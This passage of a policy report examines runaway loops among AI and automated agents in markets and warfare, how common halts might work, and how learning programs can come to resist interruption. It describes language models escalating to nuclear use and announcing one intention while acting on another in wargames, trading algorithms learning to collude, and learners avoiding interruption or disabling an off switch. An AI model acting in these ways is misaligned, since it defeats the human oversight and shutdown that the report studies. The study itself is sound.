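The attacks were also planted by researchers, and an accidental loop between honest agents may look different. Venkatesh and colleagues haven't tested CASPIAN against attackers who know how it works.

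Other work suggests warnings could come earlier. *Auditing Cascading Risks in Multi-Agent Systems via Semantic-Geometric Co-evolution* (2026) compares the meaning of agents' messages with the changing structure of their interactions and reports a mismatch several rounds before the first openly harmful message. Using the structure alone was unstable and prone to false positives.

An alarm may not identify which agent to stop. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) describes a case in which the first alarm pointed to an agent that was receiving the disturbance, and only a second stage of analysis traced it to its source. CASPIAN identified the correct origin in 73 to 86 percent of the cascades it was scored on. It identified all three main roles (the origin, the agent that amplified the cascade most and the one that passed it on) in only about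 a third to a half of them. A breaker that halts a single agent based on this evidence would often leave the cascade running.

### Finding loops before they start

Some loops are visible in a program's code, where a false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time instead of halting a market. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built IAL-Scan, a scanner that looks for places where an agent could keep calling a model or a tool without a firm limit. It traces the path from a model's output back to its next input, including steps hidden inside standard agent software, and checks whether a limit covers the whole path.

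IAL-Scan raised 74 alerts across 6,549 public projects. Manual review confirmed 68 of them in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9 percent. Two other AI-based methods flagged seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed, and there may be more that no method found. IAL-Scan's last step uses a language model to discard unlikely cases, so its results vary somewhat. Three runs on the same code found 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops.

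One of these loops was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty answer, the program added "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and tried again, with no limit on attempts. Each failure made the conversation longer, so the next attempt needed more computation. If every failure added 500 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), then after 100 failures the next attempt would have to process 50,000 tokens from those failures alone. Limiting the number of retries would fix the problem.

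Hou and colleagues exclude loops that depend on meaning, such as two agents that keep handing a task back to each other while appearing to make progress. The tool also needs the code, which firms rarely share with one another. Even with access to both booksellers' programs, checking each one separately would have found only a harmless daily price update.

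## Do AI agents make runaway loops more likely?

Most of the loops described so far, from the booksellers' prices to the 2010 flash crash, ran on simple rules. An AI agent might do better because it can notice that a price is absurd, or worse because thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake at once. In the most careful market experiment so far, language models copied one another less than professional traders did. That is reassuring about copying, but it provides little evidence about shared mistakes and almost none about loop gain.

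### How much freedom firms give their agents

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a joint survey of AI in British finance on 26 October 2026. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that few firms use AI to trade autonomously. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) gives the breakdown for agents, in which the groups overlap because a firm can use several kinds of agent.

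| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80 percent |
| Act within set restrictions | 46 percent |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22 percent |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2 percent |

Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Two percent is therefore about two firms, and even if the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 7 percent. The figure is also a share of firms rather than of money, so a large bank counts the same as a small broker. Fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to execute trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions on its own.

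These figures make a runaway loop among fully autonomous traders unlikely for now. But a loop doesn't require broad autonomy. The booksellers' programs could only change one price once a day, which would put them at most in the survey's "set restrictions" group. The 46 percent therefore matter more here than the 2 percent, but the survey doesn't show how often those firms' agents react to one another.

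The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, discussed AI agents on 19 November. The Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) warns that agents, alone or in groups, are more likely to act against their users' intentions as they take on complex tasks with little human involvement. It calls for tight access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing.

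According to Business Quarter, the committee also warned in its November assessment that agents responding to similar information could move deposits and investments faster, leaving banks and regulators less time to react. This could happen even if every agent does what its owner wants. The committee thinks the use of agents in the most important financial functions is still limited, and wants safeguards to increase as agents are given more authority.

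### Reacting alike and reacting to one another

The deposits example could involve herding, an escalating loop or both. Suppose a million customers' agents each move £10,000 out of a bank after reading the same alert. The bank loses £10 billion in deposits, but this is only herding, because no agent has reacted to another. It becomes a loop if the withdrawals make the bank look weaker and prompt other agents to withdraw.

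Total sales equal the first wave divided by (1 − loop gain), according to the cascade formula given earlier. Herding makes the first wave larger, and the loop gain determines how much more selling follows. AI agents could increase either the first wave or the loop gain while reducing the other. The table compares two invented markets with the same total sales.

| | Older programs using different signals | AI agents sharing one model |
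|---|---|---|
| First wave | 20 sales | 100 sales |
| Loop gain | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Total | 200 sales | 200 sales |
| Total if a breaker halves the gain | 36 sales | 133 sales |
| Total if a breaker halves the first wave | 100 sales | 100 sales |

A breaker that weakens each reaction works very well in the market with the strong loop but rather poorly in the market with the herd. Slowing the cycle would also give people time to interrupt the loop, but most of the herd's sales would already have happened.

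The useful controls against herding act before or during the first wave of trades. An exchange could cap the size of orders or match them in batch auctions. It could also set its circuit breaker to trip when many independent owners trade in the same direction, a pattern that may appear before the price has moved far. A halt can still help afterwards if the shared signal was false and people can correct it before trading resumes, but if the signal was true, the halt mostly postpones the fall, as in March 2020.

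Loops can also form without AI, so any test of agents has to allow for that. The Bank of England points to recent trading in South Korea, where leveraged exchange-traded funds amplified falls in share prices. These funds borrow to multiply their investors' gains and losses, and have to keep their borrowing in proportion to their assets.

Suppose investors put in $100 and the fund holds $200 of shares. If shares fall 5 percent, the holding is worth $190 and the investors' money is worth $90. The fund must now hold twice $90, or $180, so it sells $10 of shares into a falling market. If sales by all such funds push prices down by another 1 percent, the loop gain is 0.2, and the original fall of 5 percent grows to 6.25 percent. Even a clever agent running the fund would have to make the same sale, because the fund's design requires it.

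### Agents that ignored the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, tested whether language models copy one another in a market. The two Federal Reserve economists repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time. Traders acted one at a time and could see all earlier trades.

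Traders had to state what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. This showed which traders would buy, or sell, regardless of the signal. Hansen and Lee gave nearly the same instructions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, and averaged the results. The table shows how often traders chose to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one.

| How the price responded to trades | Language models | Professionals |
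|---|---|---|
| Fully | 61 percent | 46 percent |
| Slowly | 97 percent | 51 percent |
| Not at all | Over 99 percent | Not tested |

The professionals traded the same way regardless of their signal in about a fifth of decisions. The models did so in at most 9 percent, and in those cases they traded against the crowd.

Following the crowd can still be sensible, however. Suppose the price stays at 50 and two traders in a row buy, which suggests that both had good signals. A third trader has a bad signal, which cancels out one of the good ones. That leaves a 70 percent chance that the asset is worth 100, so buying at 50 still pays on average. Every later trader faces the same calculation and also buys, so the first two signals determine what everyone does. If the asset is worthless, there is a 9 percent chance that both of those signals are wrong.

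The models nearly always missed this opportunity, and their written reasoning shows why. In nearly two thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset from their private signal alone. In one session, the price had dropped from 50 to 15.52 after a run of sales. One agent argued that even a bad signal left a 30 percent chance that the asset would be worth 100, so it was worth 30 and was cheap. The agent overlooked what the earlier sales implied about other traders' signals.

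This mistake steadies a market. An agent that always values the asset at 30 or 70 will buy whenever the price is below 30 and sell whenever it is above 70, so its trades counter any large price move. The futures market lacked such buyers on the afternoon of the flash crash.

But the mistake costs money, so owners have a reason to correct it. When the price responded slowly, the ordinary agents earned an average of 3.8 lire, the experiment's currency. Hansen and Lee then ran a version whose prompt told agents when following the crowd was the best choice. Those agents earned 15 lire and herded in 47 percent of decisions. Merely telling an agent to maximise its payoff, for instance as a professional trader or a robo-adviser, hardly changed its behaviour.

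The guided version shows slight signs of a feedback loop. Following the crowd was the best choice in 82 percent of the guided agents' decisions, compared with a little over a third of the ordinary agents'. This is probably because each trade that followed the crowd made the crowd larger for the next trader.

Hansen and Lee suggest that circuit breakers can help when investors lose money by following the crowd. They expect profitable herding to be harder to deal with. For example, when depositors are leaving an insolvent bank, pausing withdrawals doesn't make the bank solvent.

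The experiment could not have produced a runaway loop like the booksellers'. Each agent traded once per round, so it never had to respond to the effects of its own trade, and none had borrowed money that a falling price could force it to repay. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their training data may have included the original study. Firms today would use much more capable models, probably with instructions closer to the guided version.

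### When there is nothing to calculate

Other experiments give mixed results. Hansen and Lee cite Henning and colleagues (2025), whose language-model traders kept prices near the asset's fundamental value. Trading this way makes bubbles less likely. Those traders knew the expected dividends and the interest rate, so they could calculate the value directly.

The older GPT models described above followed trends when higher forecasts pushed prices up, and Hashemi and colleagues' agents turned small early leads among songs into large ones. Neither task gave the agents a value they could compute, whereas the instructions in Hansen and Lee's market stated exactly how reliable each signal was.

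One possible explanation for all four results is that agents rely on their own judgement when they can calculate the answer and follow others when they can't. This is a guess, since the experiments used different models and tasks, but if it is right, it is worrying for real markets. Nobody can calculate the right price of a share during a crisis, so agents might start following others just when the market needs them to act independently.

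### The same mistake in every copy

Hansen and Lee's main result concerns only one meaning of herding, in which traders ignore their own information to follow others. The Bank is at least as worried about agents that react alike because they have similar models or data. Such agents can all sell at once even though each is following its own signal, and by Hansen and Lee's measure they would count as rational.

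A smaller test in the same paper shows how this might happen. Hansen and Lee changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then got every decision backwards, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four models, behaved much as before. Because one model failed completely, about a quarter of all decisions were wrong.

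If every firm in a market had used Claude 3.5, none of the trades would have been correct. In a real market, the equivalent might be a familiar type of announcement that suddenly means the opposite of what it used to. Better models may make such errors rarer, but the remaining errors may still be just as synchronised.

Suppose 100 firms use unrelated models, and each misreads one headline in twenty as a reason to sell. On average, five firms sell by mistake on each headline, and the chance of twenty or more doing so is roughly one in ten million. Now suppose they all switch to the same better model, which misreads one headline in a hundred. The average number of mistaken sellers falls from five to one, but all 100 firms sell together on one headline in a hundred. Each firm makes fewer mistakes after the switch, but a market-wide rush to sell is far more likely.

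British firms depend to some extent on the same suppliers. 凤凰网 reports that third parties provided 53 percent of the AI systems that firms considered most important, and that three suppliers accounted for 79 percent of reported cloud and computing relationships. Only 24 percent of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, while 81 percent relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. Firms that share a cloud provider may still use different models, and two firms can give the same model very different instructions. The figures show that shared failures are possible, but they don't measure how similarly the firms' agents would trade.

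Agents can also react to one another without causing a runaway loop. Hansen and Lee mention simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which learning algorithms, which were not language models, came to coordinate their trades for higher profits without anyone instructing them to. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned about collusion as well as volatility. A price-based breaker would probably miss collusion, because the algorithms profit from keeping their trading pattern stable.

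### What Project Logos could add

Project Logos, the joint research Breeden mentioned in her speech, is the Bank's attempt to study these questions directly. In April 2026, the Bank rejected the Treasury Committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

Business Quarter reports that the project has AI agents manage investment portfolios in simulated markets. On 27 November, it described the work as still under way and gave no results.

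Portfolio managers are a sensible group to study for herding, since they control large sums and read much the same news. Very fast loops are more likely among programs that quote prices all day. Logos can detect a loop only if the agents' own trades move the prices they see next. If the researchers fixed those prices in advance, the agents' orders can still show whether they react similarly.

### Language models in simulated crises

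War games are closer to a true escalating loop because each side responds directly to the other. They also provide much of the evidence for claims that AI would escalate a conflict, including fears of a flash war.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early and influential study by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each run, eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country for fourteen turns, choosing from actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in some runs, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

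The researchers scored each turn by adding up points for the actions taken. Posturing earned 4 points, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60, while de-escalation subtracted 2. The score is a reasonable measure of severity, but it can't serve as a loop gain, because a country that moves up one category each turn will more than double its score every time, even if it ignores its rivals.

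Those models are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), which set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn a model could announce one intention and carry out another. Payne measured escalation by where a model's chosen action fell on a long scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

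At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in about 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear attack was rare. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever gave in to its opponent or withdrew. They responded to threats by escalating more often than by complying, as one would expect in a loop with a gain above 1.

GPT-5.2 was also far more aggressive when it knew the game would end at a set time than in open-ended games, where it was restrained. This resembles the magnet effect in markets and suggests that announcing a countdown to a halt could provoke the moves the halt is meant to prevent.

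It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a real command. A government has to deal with allies, rival departments, unreliable information and officers who can stall, and its members expect to live with the result. A model in a game chooses from a menu of moves against an opponent, and it may well treat the exercise as fiction in which it is meant to use the dramatic options. A menu with many ways to escalate and few attractive ways to stop also encourages escalation.

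The two studies are good evidence that language models can escalate against one another in games that encourage it. But neither study tested human players or simple rule-based programs in the same games, so the results can't show whether AI would make a crisis worse than the people or older software it replaced would have.

### An experiment that could settle it

The evidence lacks a comparison between AI agents and older trading programs in the same market, with the same speed, borrowing and limits on orders. Researchers could build this comparison from existing parts and run it in two stages.

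The proposed herding test would fix prices in advance and show every agent the same headline, sometimes true and sometimes false. Since no agent's trade could affect another, any rush in one direction would come from the agents reacting alike to the headline. Repeating the test with agents that share one model, agents that use different models, and ordinary trading programs would show how much the shared model contributes to herding.

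To measure a loop, the researchers would let trades move prices and run each market in matched pairs. The two markets would start out identical except for a small extra sale in one of them. They would then estimate the loop gain from the number of additional sales in each round. Language models vary from run to run, so a single pair would be weak evidence. If individual estimates of the gain typically varied by 0.2 either way, reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 would take about 250 pairs with each type of trader. A difference that small matters because going from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the size of the average cascade.

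The researchers should also test agents that firms would want to use. Hansen and Lee's ordinary agents looked safe partly because they passed up profits. The researchers could let each owner adjust its agent for profit over many rounds, then measure the loop's gain again. They should also vary the share of AI agents in the market, because a few contrarian agents might steady a market that many identical ones would unsettle.

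If the AI agents showed a higher gain than the older programs under the same conditions, they would be making runaway loops more likely, and exchanges would need tighter limits on how strongly and quickly the agents react. If the gain was similar but the shared-headline test produced much larger rushes, regulators would do better to keep firms from all depending on one model. A war game could use the same matched pairs, with one side making an extra threat in one game and holding back in the other. People could play some of the games for comparison.

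## Can opposing militaries be stopped by a common mechanism?

Rival militaries have no shared operator, so any common halt depends on each side stopping its own machines and trusting the other to do the same. Governments so far have only rules for their own weapons, a few promises about nuclear launches, and older agreements that keep rival ships from colliding. For now, building on these looks more promising than the treaty-based circuit breaker Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose.

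### The pause game

Suppose two armies' drones are fighting over a border, and each army must decide whether to pause its attacks. If both pause, each scores zero. If both keep firing, the war widens and each loses 10 points. If only one pauses, its enemy gains 4 points and it loses 15, because it must now fight the war without the forces it has lost. The numbers are invented, but their order is plausible.

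| | B pauses | B keeps firing |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −15, B: +4 |
| A keeps firing | A: +4, B: −15 | A: −10, B: −10 |

A does better by firing whether B pauses (4 points instead of 0) or fires (a loss of 10 points instead of 15). B faces the same choice, so both keep firing and lose 10 points each. In this prisoner's dilemma, both governments would prefer a mutual pause to a wider war, but each would have a reason to break it.

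The pause becomes stable if attacking a paused enemy costs more than it gains. Suppose sanctions and lost allies cost the attacker 6 points, so that it ends up at −2. Neither army now wants to break a pause that the other is keeping. Neither wants to pause alone, though, so each has to estimate the probability *p* that the other will pause. Pausing is the better choice if

*p* > (*L* − *W*) / (*L* − *W* + *T*)

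where *L* is the loss from pausing alone, *W* is the loss from a wider war, and *T* is what an army loses by firing on a paused enemy. With the numbers above, that is 5 / 7, or about 71 percent. Few governments would be that sure of an enemy in the middle of a battle.

| Version of the game | Firing on a paused enemy | Pausing alone | When pausing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty for attacking | +4 | −15 | Never |
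| Sanctions | −2 | −15 | If the enemy is more than 71 percent likely to pause |
| Sanctions, and air defences stay on | −2 | −11 | If the enemy is more than 33 percent likely to pause |
| Sanctions and very strong defences | −2 | −9 | Always |

Leaving defences on therefore helps a great deal. In the last version, an army loses less by pausing alone than by fighting a wider war, so it doesn't need an agreement. Short pauses that both sides renew every few minutes would also help, because a side loses less if it quickly notices that the other has broken the pause.

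Real conflicts are rarely this symmetrical. The losing side wants time to regroup, but the winning side gains more than 4 points by continuing to fight. A pause is easiest to keep early, in a skirmish that neither government wanted.

### Two armies with two counts

The game assumes that both sides know when to pause, but with separate intelligence they would get different counts of attacks. Suppose both agree to pause when attacks reach 100 an hour, and attacks are growing by 20 percent a round. If one army overcounts by 20 percent, it will pause when the true rate is about 83 an hour. If the other undercounts by 20 percent, it won't pause until the true rate is 125, which is about 2.2 rounds later, or 45 minutes if each round takes 20 minutes.

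In practice, the second army's circuit breaker might never trip. Once the first army stops shooting, the total number of attacks falls, and the second army's count could stay below 100 while its drones keep attacking. One repair is to have one side's halt trip the other side's breaker, but the mechanism then depends on a message between enemies, which somebody could jam, fake or ignore.

A pause would also be hard to verify, for the reason Scharre gives about software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, though operators have used them with a person making the final decision to attack. The two modes differ in their settings and orders. The article adds that governments don't share a definition of an autonomous weapon.

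A neutral body able to stop both militaries' AI systems would avoid some of these problems, but governments are unlikely to accept one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs American agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system their personnel depend on. A common mechanism would therefore have to consist of separate stops, with each military controlling its own.

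### What the Patriot misread in 2003

Separate stops work only if each side's machines can recognise what the other side is doing. The Patriot, an American air-defence system that can track, classify and fire at targets with little human help, has misidentified even friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the report of the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, found that the battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path happened to fit them. The aircraft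 also failed to answer the electronic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because of an equipment fault.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice in spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Soon afterwards, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar because the aircraft's sensors had warned that the radar was tracking it. Nobody was hurt. Of the three incidents, this one came closest to an escalating loop, since one machine registered the other's defensive tracking as an attack.

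On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), commanders had responded to the Tornado's loss by keeping launchers on standby, but this left the system in automatic mode. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", and the system launched although the officer hadn't ordered anyone to fire.

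The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed the system in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that the identification equipment had performed poorly, that batteries lacked a wider picture of the airspace, and that the Patriot operated too automatically for the conditions. It recommended giving operators more control, which meant changing the software, displays and training.

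Patriots had engaged nine ballistic missiles and mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The error rate was low, about one in 20,000 flights, but flights so outnumbered missiles that there were still many errors relative to real engagements. The same problem makes most alarms from a market detector false.

This complicates the pause game's finding that leaving air defences on makes a pause much easier to keep. A battery that misidentifies a returning aircraft as a missile could break the pause by itself, and the other side would see only that its enemy had fired.

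### Limits that an army sets for itself

A military can also restrict its own weapons unilaterally. The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09*. Testing and training must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intend. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input".

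These limits resemble a circuit breaker built into each weapon. They still work when jamming blocks an order to pause. A timer would run out even in a weapon such as Russia's V2U attack drone, which can operate without radio control, according to Just Security. If an army's drones each had a 30-minute limit, its drone attacks would end within half an hour of the last launch. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour could travel at most 50 kilometres in that time, so the timer would also limit the area a mistake could affect.

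However, the directive doesn't set the number of minutes or kilometres. Those depend on the commander's intentions, and a commander can launch another wave when the first reaches its limit. The wording also leaves hard cases open. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a swarm is sent to attack a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time it arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one or have lost the target that a person approved.

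Scharre, who annotated the 2023 text for his think tank, writes that the limit on area was new, since the original 2012 directive had limited only time (CNAS, 2023). But the new text softened the duty to "ensure" that weapons would meet such conditions to "provide sufficient confidence". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for still allowing the Pentagon to waive some senior reviews of new weapons and for leaving key terms ambiguous.

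The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer apply. The memorandum calls for controllable systems, which it defines as ones that people can monitor and correct, but its main aim is to speed up the adoption of AI.

Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write some of these rules into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of how a system selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. But the bill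 also urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the office that would test the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The final law may differ from the committee's draft.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. A memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) calls for a new command for drones and robots to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

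The US State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), endorsed by more than fifty governments, covers more countries but is less specific. It states that militaries should be able to detect unintended behaviour in a system and respond, for example by disengaging or deactivating it. The declaration isn't legally binding, and China and Russia weren't among its endorsers when it took its present form in November 2023. It also leaves each government to decide what counts as unintended. A drone that attacks as its owner planned can still take part in an escalating loop, and neither the declaration nor the directive would require anyone to stop the drone.

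### Borrowing from the Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet warships used to harass each other at close range, sometimes until they collided. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required captains to keep clear of each other's formations and use agreed signals when manoeuvring nearby, and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. The two navies also agreed to meet every year to go over what had gone wrong. The agreement didn't reduce the size of either fleet or restrict where its ships could sail.

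Horowitz and Scharre propose a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for CNAS. Countries would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, and on ways to share information after an incident. The report also considers marking autonomous vehicles so that others can recognise them, and keeping them out of certain areas.

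The 1972 agreement addressed an easier problem than the one in the pause game. Neither navy gained anything from a collision, so neither had much reason to cheat once both knew the rules. An agreement on autonomous systems should likewise work best when the main danger is a misunderstanding, as on peacetime patrols. It would be much weaker in a war, when firing first can bring an advantage.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI system patrolling a border could mistake warning shots for an attack and return fire, or recommend doing so. Such an agreement between two neighbours might cover this case by defining in advance what a warning looks like, setting a minimum distance between patrols, and barring machines from answering a single shot with fire. The last rule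 would directly lower the loop gain, because small provocations would no longer produce a response.

Opposing militaries could also agree on a signal that means "my systems have stopped attacking". Digital signatures would make the signal hard for a third party to fake, but they can't prove that the sender is honest. The law of war already forbids misusing a flag of truce, and a pause signal could have the same status. Anyone who abused it would then face a legal and diplomatic penalty, which is what made the pause stable in the game. Other governments would still need time to establish what had happened.

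Such rules require each side to reveal something about how its machines behave. An enemy that knows a drone never responds to a single shot can fire single shots at it. Governments will therefore probably accept rules on distance and signals sooner than rules on when to fire.

Hotlines are an older and simpler mechanism. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline lets leaders explain an accident before the other side retaliates, but only if retaliation takes minutes rather than seconds and the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined.

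### RAND's wargame

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, used a wargame to explore how autonomous weapons might affect a crisis. The game was set in a future East Asia where the United States, China and their neighbours all relied heavily on AI and uncrewed vehicles. The players could decide how much freedom to give their machines.

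In the wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. Players also changed their machines' level of autonomy to show resolve. Handing control to machines makes a threat more believable, for the same reason that it makes an accident more likely. This is a problem for any shared halt, because a pause would need to reduce autonomy when leaders may want to increase it publicly.

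The researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, because attacking them puts lives at risk. If so, replacing crews with drones could encourage small attacks that a government would once have thought too dangerous. But losing a drone may provoke less retaliation than losing a crew, so the change could either raise or lower loop gain.

One wargame can illustrate what might happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often it would. The players had no common halt mechanism, and RAND didn't run the same crisis without autonomous weapons for comparison. Still, people commanded both sides, so the game isn't open to the objection that language models in the crisis simulations may have been acting out fiction.

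### The UN talks and the nuclear exception

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the latest round ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a legally binding deal in 2026. Before the meeting, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules, but they failed. Opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

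The talks take place under a convention that 128 countries have ratified, and any one of them can block a decision. If each independently had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, all 128 would agree only about 28 percent of the time. But countries influence one another, and most already support working towards a treaty. The obstacle is a few powers that expect to gain from these weapons, and their machines are the ones a common halt would most need to cover. In a podcast interview for the Carnegie Council, Scharre called it an open question whether countries would reach any agreement.

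A treaty between willing countries could avoid the veto, as the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did. It would set a standard, but it couldn't stop a loop between the armies of two countries that hadn't signed. Even the binding rules that campaigners want would mostly cover human control over individual attacks. The talks were not about a halt that applies to both sides at once.

Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States committed to keeping people in control of decisions to use them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle for the United States and China. These are political statements without inspections, and Russia took no part in either. They also cover only the final decision, so a leader who orders a launch because an AI system has wrongly reported an attack is still formally in control.

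The Senate committee's bill would turn the American promise into law by banning using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It wouldn't ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed that ban in a separate bill in June 2026.

Promising to keep a person in decisions to use nuclear weapons has been easier because it fits the most favourable version of the pause game. A government loses little by keeping a person in a decision it hopes never to take, even if its rival cheats. Conventional drones offer an advantage every day, so a government would lose much more by making the same promise about them.

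### How to test a shared halt

Two rival navies could test a common halt mechanism in peacetime with unarmed drones. The United States and China would be a useful pair, since their officers have met to discuss safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. Each side would run its own circuit breaker, and the two would exchange only a pause signal. Observers would record how long the second side took to stop after the first, how many drones kept operating, and how often a pause began without good reason. Some runs should include jamming and a faulty sensor on one side.

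A single successful public demonstration would prove very little about how reliably the two sides can pause. If they completed 59 pauses in a row without a failure, they could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in twenty would fail under the same conditions.

In the most informative runs, observers would secretly instruct one side to keep some drones attacking during a pause, then record whether the other side noticed. In the game above, an attacker gained 4 points and lost 6 to sanctions. If sanctions apply only when the victim detects a violation, cheating stops being worthwhile once the victim detects more than two-thirds of violations. If the detection rate were well below that, the pause couldn't hold, however well the signal worked.

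An exercise can't reproduce the temptation to cheat when a war is going badly. The next step would be to use the signal on real patrols and compare both sides' records of each encounter, as the American and Soviet navies did every year. The register of near misses in the Senate's draft bill could supply the American records, but the other navy would have to keep a similar register and share it.

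## Will AI systems stop when told, and who may order it?

A pause signal between rival navies is useful only if each navy's drones obey it, and exchanges, grid operators and AI companies also depend on machines that stop when told to. Researchers have shown how to keep some simple learning programs from learning to resist interruption, but their proofs don't cover AI agents built on language models. Halting such an agent through the ordinary software around it is more dependable, and OpenAI's system for doing so takes up to 35 seconds. Few laws specify who may order an AI system to stop.

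### How a program learns to avoid interruption

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn the most reward. Frequent interruptions change the rewards and therefore what the program learns. Suppose a trading program can enter a busy market, where a trade earns £10, or a quiet one, where it earns £6. Half the time, a supervisor pulls the program out of the busy market before it can trade. Entering that market then earns only £5 on average, so the program learns to stay in the quiet one, even though the supervisor meant only to prevent a few risky trades. A program with a wider range of actions might instead learn to disable the off switch.

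A program can also learn to seek interruption. Suppose it can make a bet with equal chances of winning £10 and losing £12, which loses £1 on average. If the supervisor cancels half of the losing bets in time, the same bet gains £2 on average. The program then learns to make bad bets and rely on the supervisor to cancel losing ones.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a learner that does not learn to prevent interruptions or to seek them. An interruption temporarily replaces the learner's own choices with some fixed behaviour, such as leaving the market. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite being interrupted, it ends up behaving in the way that would be best if nobody were ever going to interrupt it.

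They proved that a common method called Q-learning already qualifies, while another, Sarsa, needs a small change. The two methods differ in how they value an action that leads to further choices:

Q-learning: value of an action = immediate reward + value of the best next action

Sarsa: value of an action = immediate reward + value of the next action actually taken

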